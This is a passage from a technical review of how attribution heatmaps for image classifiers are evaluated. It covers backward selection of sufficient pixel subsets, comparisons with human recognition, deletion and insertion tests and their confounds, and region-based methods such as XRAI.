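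$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images in direction j. If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, d is 10.

Each of the small colour images consists of 3,072 numbers. For real photographs of one category, d was about 10. For the images that an ordinary network accepted, it was about 3,060, so an image could vary in almost any way and still be confidently classified as a cat. Even for the most robust of the 18 networks studied, d was about 250. Nearly all the generated images looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer, and only for some categories. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test images produced nothing recognisable. These results concern generated images, so they are only indirect evidence about heatmaps, but they show that even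 a robust network accepts many images that a person would reject.

Training larger and newer networks on more data does not by itself solve the problem. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, using images made up of 150,528 numbers each. Images that matched "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 directions, and so did images that matched a string of random letters. Vision transformers, a newer type of network that cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another, show some signs of progress. Jiang and colleagues found that transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks under both blur and warping. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering improved heatmaps less for transformers than for convolutional networks, but they think a different mechanism may be involved,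 so the smaller improvement does not show that transformers use evidence as people do.

### What a perfect attribution method would leave

An attribution method that was always right about what a network had computed would be free of the roughness due to rectified linear units and of vanishing gradients, because both arise only when a method uses the effect of a tiny change to stand for a whole contribution. Most of the checkerboard would disappear too, though a trace might remain in networks with strides if these do draw more evidence from some positions than from others. The arbitrary shifts in raw scores would remain, because a quantity added to every category's raw score is part of each one. To remove them, the method would have to explain the probabilities instead.

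Cancellation would remain because the classifier does add 10 and −9. The method could report the patch totals of 1 and 6 instead, but someone would first have to choose the patch boundaries, which the formula does not determine. Redundancy would also remain. A perfect method would detect that a and b can replace each other, but it could not record this with one number per pixel.

An accurate heatmap has to show a network's non-robust features and its reliance on texture, and only a differently trained network would be free of them. Even a perfect heatmap of an ordinary network could therefore be full of dots, and a test that deleted those dots one at a time would still create edges that were never in the photograph.

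## Experiments that keep only a few pixels

Researchers can also reverse the deletion test by deleting nearly the whole image to see how few pixels a network needs to keep its answer. This needs no heatmap, because running the network on the remaining pixels shows directly whether they are enough. A faulty attribution method therefore cannot cause a mismatch between these pixels and the ones people find relevant. The remaining possible causes are that the network uses evidence people do not use and that the deletion damages the image.

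Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, made the most direct comparison of this kind between networks and people. They looked for sufficient input subsets. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set S of an image's pixels for which

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside S masked, $f_c$ is the network's confidence in category c, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. Masking a pixel replaces it with the mean value over all images.

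### Backward selection

Their search procedure, backward selection, works from the whole image down to nothing and then part of the way back.

1. Run the network on the whole image and note the category it predicts.
2. Mask one pixel, record the confidence in that category, and put the pixel back. Do this for every pixel that is still visible.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose absence lowered the confidence least.
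4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixel is left, and keep a list of the order.
5. Starting from the fully masked image, restore pixels in reverse order, the last one removed coming first, until the confidence reaches the threshold.

The pixels restored in step 5 are the sufficient input subset. To compare sets of equal size, Carter and colleagues skipped that step and kept the last 5% or 10% of pixels on the list.

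Backward selection removes evidence against the category early, and it keeps pixels with large weights after removing the neighbours that cancelled them. In the four-pixel classifier from earlier, 10a − 9b + 3c + 3d, masking b raises the score from 7 to 16, so the procedure removes b first. It then removes c and d, which lowers the score to 13 and then 10, and leaves a alone with a higher score than the whole image had. The procedure correctly finds that a is enough, but a and b together contributed only 1 of the original 7.

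The search is slow. It takes about half a million runs of the network for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and Carter and colleagues put the number at about 4 billion for a photograph of 299 by 299. For large images they therefore used the gradient to estimate the effects of masking each pixel all at once, and removed 100 pixels per step. The resulting sets are still sufficient, because the network's confidence is checked at the end, but they may be larger than necessary. Even the slow version does not guarantee the smallest set. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest set is computationally intractable under several definitions, and that even approximating its size is intractable. The sizes below are therefore upper limits on the size of the smallest sufficient set.

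### Fifty-one pixels out of 1,024

The first collection was CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten categories. Carter and colleagues trained three convolutional networks, all mid-2010s designs, on whole pictures. They then tested each network on the 5% of pixels that backward selection had kept for it, about 51 per picture, and on a random 5%. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of new networks trained and tested only on such subsets.

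| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so a random 5% of the pixels was useless to the original networks, while the selected 5% was almost as good as the whole picture. As the four-pixel example suggests, the networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the whole picture, by 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. On average, 22 to 26 pixels were enough for 99% confidence. Networks are often overconfident, so Carter and colleagues also adjusted the confidences to match actual accuracy. For ResNet18, the average subset then grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture.

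They then asked four people to classify 100 of the test pictures, ten from each category, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants saw every picture with 5% of its pixels first, then with 30%, then with 50%, so that an easier version never gave away a harder one. Their accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Someone else had earlier estimated human accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 pictures at roughly 94%. Carter and colleagues suspect that people did better than guessing at 5% because of colour, since a few blue dots suggest sky, and therefore an airplane or a bird.

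The test had only four participants, who had no practice. They did not see a random 5% of pixels for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the network's chosen pixels are harder for people to classify than 51 random ones. But the difference between 19% and 95% is far too large for these weaknesses to explain. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise as evidence.

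### Borders, plates and bamboo

On the larger photographs of ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average 9.14% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. The average ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40.0% for "English foxhound". Many of the remaining pixels lay outside the object. They followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light. Across 1,000 photographs, the pixels were concentrated along the borders of the image, although the objects are usually near the centre.

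Bamboo is real evidence for a panda, and people use it too. Border pixels are harder to interpret because the search itself can favour them. On CIFAR-10, the subsets for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge, and Carter and colleagues traced this to the way their program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. When they broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. The faster, gradient-based search also produced subsets concentrated at the edges on CIFAR-10, while the slow search on the same ResNet18 did not. ImageNet photographs are too large for the slow search, so nobody can make that comparison there. Carter and colleagues reply that every subset is sufficient, whichever search found it. They are right that border pixels alone can be enough for the model to reach its decision, but this doesn't show that the model relied on them when the whole photograph was visible.

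They also report, with some surprise, that the most salient pixels were often among the first removed. Redundancy could explain this. If removing one patch of fur has little effect while others remain, the search may remove much of a dog early.

Inception v3 kept most of its accuracy on its selected 10% of pixels (73.9%, against 77.2% for whole photographs), but ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. With 20% of the pixels, ResNet50 reached 68.4%. The ImageNet experiment had no human participants, so the claim that these subsets are unrecognisable to people is based on looking at examples.

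### Enough for a decision, or used in it

Backward selection looks for pixels that keep the network's confidence high, so it is no surprise that the pixels it finds do so. There are more than 10^86 ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels. The random subsets show that a typical choice fails, but a search guided by the network's confidence will find exceptions, whatever makes them work. Carter and colleagues stress that their subsets differ from adversarial examples because the surviving pixels keep their original values, but backward selection determines which 973 other pixels change.

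The masked pictures are also out of distribution, and the table gives some indication of how much this matters. New networks trained on random 5% subsets reached 50% to 54% accuracy, so a random 5% of the pixels holds a good deal of information about the category. The ordinary networks reached only about 10% on the same kind of picture. They could classify masked pictures only when the search had chosen the pixels to suit them.

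Other networks also classified these subsets poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained on the same data from a different random start, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns, each sufficient for classification, and that each network happens to learn its own. The results are equally consistent with the subsets exploiting quirks in how one particular set of weights responds to damaged pictures.

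These results also affect how to interpret the human score. People scored 19.2% on the selected pixels, and a near-identical network scored 25.8%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples of pictures, but most of the gap seems to be between network A and all other observers, including the near-identical network. A test that used network A's pixels and compared people only with network A would make any other observer seem unable to recognize the pictures.

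The retraining results are the best evidence on the other side. The new networks in the table learned from pixel subsets of the training pictures and then classified pixel subsets of unseen test pictures almost as accurately as networks with access to whole images. Retraining also worked when the new network had a different design from the one that selected the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns, which generalise to new pictures from the same collection. Such patterns would be related to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

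One of Carter and colleagues' results suggests that something else contributes. A ResNet20 trained and tested on pixel subsets selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.88% accuracy, whereas a ResNet20 using whole pictures reached 92.52%. Removing 95% of a picture cannot add information about what it shows, so the extra accuracy probably comes from the ResNet18. It kept the pixels that supported its own prediction and so may have revealed that prediction to the ResNet20, perhaps through the positions of the pixels alone. The networks trained on subsets also did badly on whole pictures, with 21% accuracy for both ResNets and 42% for VGG16. Carter and colleagues point out that whole pictures are out of distribution for these networks, and that they may not rely on the same features as the original networks.

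On ImageNet the selection mattered less. New Inception v3 networks reached 71.4% accuracy on selected 10% pixel subsets and 64.5% on random ones. When an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's top five, the random subsets did slightly better, with 85.4% against 83.7%. A random tenth of a large photograph contains most of the information that a network can learn from any tenth.

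Carter and colleagues conclude from this that if a network relies solely on pixels that mean nothing to people, a faithful attribution method should output those pixels, however nonsensical they look. Methods that lean towards human expectations may then mislead users into thinking that the network works as intended. The argument is sound, but the experiment does not fully establish its premise that the network relies solely on such pixels. A subset of pixels can be sufficient for a decision without being what the network used to reach it. For example, if the score is max(a, b) and both pixels are 1, either pixel is sufficient on its own, and backward selection keeps whichever one the tie-break favours.

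The results of two remedies are consistent with either interpretation. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, as one would expect if each network relies on different pixels. Input dropout, which blanks a random fifth of the pixels in training and testing, also made them larger. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.17% to 94.15% but raised its accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones from 75.1% to 80.4%. Carter and colleagues think that dropout disrupts the spurious patterns. It also trains the network on pictures with holes, so stray dots on a blank background affect its output less.

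### The smallest pictures that people recognise

People can also depend on a small part of a picture. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or reduced their resolution step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. They called the last picture that people could still recognise a minimal recognisable image. One more small reduction sharply lowered the share of people who recognised it, by an average of 0.71. This drop, which they call the recognition gap, was 0.14 for computer vision algorithms on the same pictures. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the algorithms lacked.

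Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, object that people, not machines, had selected the pictures. They repeated the search with a network, BagNet-33, in place of the participants. BagNet-33 bases its decisions on patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and its recognition gap on its own minimal images was 0.99. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops for computational versions of the minimal images. Funke and colleagues mention a further experiment in which the network had a moderately high gap on fragile images that a machine had selected, while people had a low one. They conclude that people and machines are both sensitive to tiny reductions, and differ only in exactly which features are minimal for each.

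The same objection applies to the 19.2%. Carter and colleagues showed people pixels that a network had selected, just as Ullman and colleagues tested algorithms on crops that people had selected. In both cases, the side that had no part in the selection did worse or reacted less. A fair comparison would run backward selection on a person, but that would take half a million judgements for one small picture.

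The two experiments also differ in which pixels they can keep. A crop keeps neighbouring pixels together, so a minimal recognisable image always looks like a piece of something, while backward selection can keep any pixels in the image. This difference in method accounts for some of the contrast between a recognisable scrap of a photograph and meaningless scattered dots, regardless of how people and networks process images.

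### Recent networks and recent searches

The networks that Carter and colleagues studied are now history, and later work has tried other searches on newer ones. The most detailed test of how little a vision transformer needs is SEAMS, a method that Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Pixels Are Enough?* It doesn't remove pixels one at a time. Each pixel gets a weight between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep), and the method adjusts all the weights together over as many as 2,000 rounds so as to minimise

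$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\| g(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{x})) - g(x) \right\|^2\right] + \lambda \alpha$$

Here g is the output to preserve, such as the probability of one category, and x is the original image. The composite $\tilde{x}$ keeps the selected pixels and replaces the rest with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy of x. $\mathcal{A}$ is a random change such as a crop, a rotation or a slight blur, and α is the share of the image that the mask may keep. The second term penalizes keeping pixels.

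With masks that kept an average of 1.5% of the image, the transformer ViT-B/16 still assigned the category a probability of 96.0%. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, assigned it 89.8% with 1.0% of the image. These are averages over only ten photographs, and in both cases a blurred copy filled the rest of the picture. The results depend heavily on the fill. For the smaller transformer ViT-S/16, the average probability was 93.4% with blur and 68.2% with plain grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, changing the fill from blur to grey lowered the probability from 100% to 26.1%. Trędowicz and colleagues accept this, and describe their masks as sufficient only together with the fill.

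They also kept the top 10% of pixels and estimated the missing ones from their neighbours. ViT-B/16 then gave the category a probability of 74.2%, and another transformer, DeiT-III-B/16, gave it 76.3%. The best rival method reached 56.4% and 58.9%. Their control on other networks makes these figures less impressive. With ViT-S/16, the SEAMS pixels scored 58.8% and a random scatter of 10% of pixels scored 51.6%, because estimating the gaps from an even scatter restores much of the photograph. Integrated Gradients scored 28.3%, well below random. The margin over random was larger for ConvNeXt-Tiny (67.7% against 43.9%), but a large share of the retained probability still comes from filling the gaps.

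Later work by Trędowicz and colleagues supports Carter and colleagues' finding that different networks have different sufficient pixels. They measured the overlap between two masks by dividing the area the masks share by the total area they cover. The overlap was about 0.13 between masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and about 0.6 between repeated runs on the same network, so chance in the search explains only part of the disagreement. The masks still transferred quite well. Those made for ViT-S/16 scored 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, and those made for ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 60.3% on ViT-S/16, both about nine percentage points higher than a random scatter of pixels.

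The SEAMS masks differ from the older subsets most in appearance. They form compact patches on the object, which Trędowicz and colleagues call visually interpretable. The random crops, rotations and blurs probably help, because they would disrupt any pattern that depends on the exact position of single pixels. The masks still omit much that the network could use. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep only one or a few strawberries, since those are enough.

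Other recent searches have also found recognisable parts. In *EXP-CAM* (2025), about 2% of the pixels, mainly on the face and fur, were enough for an image to be confidently classified as an otter. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) builds its sufficient sets from whole segments of the image instead of single pixels. For photographs that a ResNet-101 classified as Egyptian cats, the sets contained a left or right eye or ear, and one picture could have three to six such sets. ResNet-101 belongs to the same family as the networks that Carter and colleagues tested, so newer networks alone cannot explain the recognisable parts. The size of the pieces probably matters a good deal.

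The size of a sufficient set is not a simple measure of quality either. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, and took this to suggest that overinterpretation causes errors. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared minimal sufficient sets across many architectures and found larger sets for misclassified images. They also found that the size and position of the sets depend on the architecture, with ConvNeXt and a transformer family called EVA differing most from the rest. The disagreement over misclassified images may come from differences in the networks, the pictures or the search method.

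Hardly anyone has directly repeated the 2021 experiment on transformers. Carter and colleagues applied their gradient-based search to one vision transformer, with 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and the example they show looks as meaningless as those from the older networks. SEAMS finds tidy patches in the same type of network. Both kinds of subset can keep a transformer's confidence high, so neither alone shows which pixels it used when given the whole photograph.

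## Deleting single pixels and deleting regions on trained networks

The simplest deletion tests leave the trained network unchanged and overwrite pixels with black, grey, noise or similar filler. The network's score then falls partly because the image has lost evidence, which is the effect the tests were designed to measure, and partly because the overwriting creates damage that would lower the score anywhere in the image. How much each contributes depends on the size and arrangement of the deleted pieces, and therefore on what the heatmap looks like.

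### Three methods on three collections

Samek and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind. They took 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. A network trained on ImageNet classified the ImageNet photographs, and one trained on MIT Places classified both sets of scenes. Following the procedure described earlier, they replaced 100 small windows, covering 15.7% of each picture, with random values. They used random values so that a region would count as relevant only if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowered the score.

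They compared a random order of deletion with three attribution methods: the gradient, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Deconvolution sends the network's output backwards through its filters and drops negative signals, which removes evidence against the category. LRP divides the actual score among the pixels and gives negative values to evidence against the category.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random order. Gradient heatmaps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than random. This does not make the gradient wrong, because the test did not evaluate what gradient heatmaps measure. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel for the greatest effect, and random fill ignores that direction. Samek and colleagues make this point when they explain why their result is compatible with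 the success of adversarial examples.

The lead over the random order was much larger on ImageNet than on the scene images. Samek and colleagues suggest that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so even random deletions remove some of it, whereas the background of an object photograph matters less.

The LRP heatmaps were also the simplest, averaging about 154 kilobytes as PNG files, against 164 to 167 for deconvolution and 177 to 183 for the gradient. Samek and colleagues counted this in LRP's favour, but it also means the heatmaps differed in texture as well as in the regions they highlighted. A heatmap with a few solid areas produces a few large patches of noise, while a grainy one scatters small squares of noise across the picture. If scattered damage hurts a network more, the test favoured the grainy heatmaps, and LRP still did best. The same effect might help explain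 the odd result on SUN397, because a random order scatters its windows more evenly than almost any heatmap does.

### A heatmap borrowed from another photograph

Grabska-Barwińska wanted to measure how much damage the arrangement alone does. A random order is a poor control because its texture differs from that of the heatmap being tested, so she used a heatmap that the same method computed for a different photograph.

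She also changed what the test records. Samek and colleagues deleted a fixed amount and measured the score, while she kept deleting until the network changed its answer and then recorded how much of the image had gone:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert x_s \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_s$ is the image when the answer changes, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values. $e$ is the share of the image's signal that has been deleted, which is smaller than the share of pixels deleted. If all pixels are equally bright and deletion sets them to zero, an $e$ of 4% means that about 8% of the pixels are gone. A good heatmap should give a low $e$ when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and a high $e$ when the least relevant are deleted first.

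Her final measure subtracts the control:

$$\delta e = e(\text{own heatmap}) - e(\text{borrowed heatmap})$$

Without the subtraction, deleting the most relevant pixels first was nearly useless for comparing attribution methods on VGG-16. Removing about 4% of the signal changed the network's answer regardless of which method produced the heatmap, and the plain gradient looked as good as methods that are far better when judged by eye. Deleting the least relevant pixels first did separate the methods, but it ranked them differently.

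The borrowed heatmaps explain much of this. On VGG-16, deleting pixels using a single-layer heatmap from the wrong photograph changed the answer after about 10% of the signal had gone, with little difference between layers. After subtracting this control, the two orders of deletion gave similar rankings of the methods. With a heatmap averaged over all of VGG-16's layers, deleting the least relevant pixels first removed about 15 percentage points more signal before the answer changed than with a borrowed heatmap. Deleting the most relevant pixels first removed about 8 points less.

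Heatmaps averaged over several layers are smoother than those from one layer. Even on the wrong photographs, they allowed more signal to be removed before the network's answer changed, whichever order the pixels were deleted in. Smoothness therefore gives a heatmap an unearned advantage when the least relevant pixels go first and an unearned handicap when the most relevant go first. Testing the same heatmaps in opposite orders could lead to opposite conclusions about whether smoothing helps.

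Some researchers delete in both orders and report the gap between the results, hoping that the general damage from deletion cancels out. It would cancel if deletion guided by a borrowed heatmap did equal damage in both orders, but Grabska-Barwińska found that it did not, and that the difference varied from layer to layer. Reporting the gap reduces some artefacts, but it does not replace the borrowed-heatmap control.

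The control is probably too strict. Most ImageNet photographs show their object near the centre, so a heatmap from another photograph often covers part of the right object by chance, and subtracting its score removes some of the real heatmap's legitimate credit. The control also relies on grain doing about as much damage on an object as on the background.

Coarse heatmaps still did well under this test. In ResNet-50, the most informative heatmaps came from the top two layers, where the network has shrunk the image to a 7-by-7 grid. Deleting pixels in these heatmaps' order, least relevant first, removed about 10 points more signal than using borrowed heatmaps, compared with about 2 points for the gradient. The borrowed heatmaps were just as coarse, so smoothness alone cannot explain the difference. The deletion order can still matter somewhat, because a coarse heatmap that correctly identifies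 the background removes it in large connected pieces.

### Blurring a heatmap

If a heatmap's texture affects its score, blurring the heatmap should change the score even though blurring adds no information about the network. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested this on ImageNet photographs. They first compared eight attribution methods. Methods with fine, sparse heatmaps, such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, did better on deletion and worse on insertion than methods with coarse heatmaps, such as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

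They then blurred the heatmaps of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and repeated the tests. Insertion scores improved considerably, while deletion scores became slightly worse. The table shows three other measures. Average drop is the percentage of confidence the network loses when every pixel of the image is multiplied by its heatmap value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Confidence gain is the share of images for which this multiplication raises confidence. The third is the pointing game, the test with hand-drawn boxes that Petsiuk and colleagues also ran.

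| Measure | Integrated Gradients | Same, blurred | SmoothGrad | Same, blurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 96.85% | 44.99% | 96.99% | 49.11% |
| Confidence gain (higher is better) | 1.81% | 21.88% | 1.67% | 15.12% |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.72% | 82.12% | 89.45% | 88.96% |

The change in average drop is so large because a sparse heatmap has a few values near 1 and very many near 0. Multiplying the image by it makes the picture almost black, however well the heatmap ranks the pixels. Vandersmissen and Oramas therefore tried a version of average drop that leaves the top-ranked half of the pixels unchanged and blacks out the rest. For Integrated Gradients heatmaps, this raised the rank correlation between average drop and insertion from −0.35 to 0.24 (1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed ones). For SmoothGrad, the correlation rose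 from −0.35 to 0.23.

Blurring may have changed the scores because the tests respond to texture, in which case a heatmap can move up one ranking and down another without becoming more accurate. It may also have made these heatmaps more accurate by averaging out the grain that pooling and strides put into gradients. Muzellec and colleagues argued for something close to this second explanation when they filtered gradients. The two explanations are hard to separate here because insertion and deletion moved in opposite directions, and Vandersmissen and Oramas did not use a borrowed heatmap as a control.

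Single-pixel deletion does not always favour sparse heatmaps either. In their own comparison, Petsiuk and colleagues reported the best deletion score for a method with smooth, coarse heatmaps. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues ranked eight methods by their average scores over ten networks, deleting 448 pixels at a time. Grad-CAM and the method of Petsiuk and colleagues were in the top three on both deletion and insertion. Half of those networks were adversarially trained, and some of the competing methods were different, so the studies do not directly contradict each other. They show that sparsity is one of several influences on the deletion score.

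### Scores that follow the network's confidence

Nourelahi and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional networks to find out whether adversarially trained networks are easier to explain. The adversarially trained networks scored better on deletion for every group of attribution methods, but the ordinary networks always scored better on insertion.

The adversarially trained networks were less confident than the ordinary ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave its answers an average probability of 0.89, and the adversarially trained version gave 0.56. For AlexNet, an older and smaller network, the figures were 0.79 and 0.41. A curve that starts lower has less area under it, which counts as good on deletion and bad on insertion.

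In an invented example, two networks have equally good heatmaps, so deletion lowers both scores by the same proportion at every step. The average height of each curve is 20% of its starting height. A network that starts at 0.90 then has a deletion area of 0.18, and one that starts at 0.50 has an area of 0.10, so the less confident network looks better by deletion area. The more confident network looks better under AOPC, which measures the average drop from the start, 0.72 for the first network and 0.40 for the second. The two measures therefore agree only within a single network.

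Nourelahi and colleagues found that this effect dominated their results. The rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion area was 0.88 across networks, and it was 0.78 across single images, pooled over networks and attribution methods. In one example, an ordinary GoogLeNet and its adversarially trained version had very similar heatmaps for a photograph of a pay phone, but the adversarially trained version's heatmap scored better on deletion and the ordinary network's scored better on insertion. They advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs.

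This also changes how to interpret an experiment at the end of Samek and colleagues' paper. They tested heatmaps at successive stages of training a network on CIFAR-10 and found that AOPC rose with the network's performance. They suggested that a better-trained network captures the relevant structure of an image and so produces more meaningful heatmaps, which might make it possible to judge a network without labelled test images. But a network usually becomes more confident as it trains, and a higher starting score leaves more room for a drop, so AOPC could have risen even if the heatmaps had not improved.

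When a study compares several heatmaps for the same network and images, the starting scores are identical, so the network's initial confidence cannot favour any heatmap. It can still affect which images carry the most weight in an average. Dividing each score by its starting value would remove this weighting and the effect of initial confidence on comparisons between networks, but networks could still differ in how they respond to damaged images.

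### What a change in the raw score measures

Researchers also have to choose which output to record, and some have recorded the raw score. Raw scores can shift without affecting the answer, and Srinivas and Fleuret have a second reason for advising against using them.

A classifier's raw scores can double as a rough model of what images of each category look like. If all categories are equally common, the implied probability density of image $x$ in category $i$ is

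$$p(x \mid i) = \frac{C\, e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

where $f_i$ is the raw score, $C$ is the number of categories and $Z$ is a constant that makes the densities add up properly. Comparing a damaged image $x'$ with the original makes both constants cancel:

$$\log \frac{p(x' \mid i)}{p(x \mid i)} = f_i(x') - f_i(x)$$

A deletion test on raw scores records the right-hand side. On this reading, it measures how much less typical of its category the picture has become, not whether the network can still tell that category from the others. Suppose a picture has raw scores of 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", and these are the only categories. The probability of "dog" is 98.2%. If deletion lowers the scores to 7 and 3, the raw score for "dog" falls by 5 but its probability is still 98.2%.

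The implied model of images can also be bad. Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to small photographs and found that an ordinary ResNet assigned a higher density to the noisy pictures than to the real ones, so noise could raise the raw score. Their noise covered the whole picture, so the result does not carry over exactly to windows of noise, but it is a reason to distrust a test that combines random fill with raw scores.

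Probabilities have their own drawback, because the probability of one category also depends on its rivals. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a photograph of a cat and a dog. When only the cat is visible, the probability of "cat" is close to 1, and adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. Deleting the dog therefore raises the score for "cat", although the cat has not changed. This correctly reflects how the network chooses between the two categories, but it will confuse someone who wants to know what makes the animal a cat.

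### How far the tests agree

Deletion and insertion have many settings, so a researcher needs to know which ones change the outcome. Vandersmissen and Oramas applied two reliability checks from earlier work, both of which use rank correlations. Internal consistency compares versions of the same test, and inter-method reliability measures whether two different tests score heatmaps by the same standard.

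For the first check, they varied the fill and whether they deleted a single pixel or a square of 9 by 9 pixels around the highest-ranked pixel. All the figures below are for ResNet-50.

| What changes between the two versions | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill only, single pixels | 0.965 | 0.816 |
| Fill only, squares | 0.966 | 0.807 |
| Unit only, mean colour as fill | 0.890 | 0.873 |
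| Unit only, other fill | 0.897 | 0.948 |
| Both | 0.872 to 0.881 | 0.775 to 0.786 |

The other fill was random noise for deletion and a blurred copy of the picture for insertion. In the deletion tests, switching from pixels to squares changed the rankings more than switching from the mean colour to noise did. In the insertion tests, the choice of fill changed the rankings more than the choice between pixels and squares. Vandersmissen and Oramas point out that blurring removes less information than the mean colour or noise does, so the changes of fill in the two columns are not equally drastic.

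They conclude that the settings affect the size of the scores a lot but the rankings only a little. That is reassuring for researchers who only want to know which of several heatmaps is best. However, the network's confidence may explain part of the agreement. An image that the network classifies with great confidence tends to have a large area under every version of the curve, and this alone would produce high correlations across images.

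The second check was more troubling, because Vandersmissen and Oramas found that insertion and deletion disagreed. Once they had reversed the scales where necessary so that a high rank always meant a good heatmap, the correlation between the two tests was between −0.64 and −0.715 for each of the eight attribution methods. They infer that the tests reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation, since insertion measures how well the network does with only the top-ranked pixels and deletion measures how badly it does without them.

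Confidence offers a simpler explanation for at least part of this. A picture with a high starting score has a large area under both curves, which is good for insertion and bad for deletion. Nourelahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the two areas, without reversing either scale, and traced it to confidence. They note that Tomsett and colleagues had also found the two scores highly correlated in 2020. In the later study, eight very different attribution methods had nearly identical figures. This also supports the confidence explanation, since a real conflict over what makes a heatmap good should depend more on the heatmap.

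The split between sparse and coarse methods needs a separate explanation because it appears among methods tested on the same images and network. Here the two tests do seem to favour different methods. Restoring a connected piece of an object gives a convolutional network something its filters can detect, while restoring scattered pixels gives it very little. But removing scattered pixels can disturb many filters at once.

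### Scoring regions instead of pixels

Many of these difficulties come from treating pixels one by one, and some researchers have concluded that the pixel is the wrong unit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the example of a bicycle. People can still recognise it with one pixel missing, but it is much harder to recognise without a wheel or the drive chain. Each of the wheel's pixels is unimportant alone, so the importance of the wheel cannot be worked out from theirs.

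The same paper gives a small example of how unstable the score of a single pixel can be. Suppose a model's output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ as long as neither of its two inputs exceeds 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both do. When both inputs are 4, the output is 16, and Integrated Gradients assigns 10 to the first input and 6 to the second. When both are 1.5, the output is 6, and the method assigns 2.5 and 3.5. The scores correctly add up to the output in both cases, but the order of importance reverses even though the same formula, $3x_1 + x_2$, applies. This happens because the method adds up gradients along the path, including those from the range where the other formula holds.

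Kapishnikov and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation. They built a score that reached 1 only when two pixels both had the value 127 and dropped below one half at every other point of a coarse grid. Both pixels were essential, but Integrated Gradients sometimes assigned zero attribution to one of them, although the two attributions always summed to 1. They concluded that sums over regions are more reliable than the values of single pixels, and based their attribution method XRAI on this idea.

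XRAI works in three stages.

1. Divide the picture into segments of similar colour. XRAI does this six times with different settings, so that small and large segments overlap, and widens each segment by five pixels so that edges fall inside it.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients twice, starting once from a black image and once from a white one, and combine the results. With a black start alone, black pixels always receive zero, so the dark body of a beetle gets no credit.
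3. Choose the segment with the highest attribution per pixel, then the next highest, counting only pixels that earlier segments have not covered. The order of choice is the ranking.

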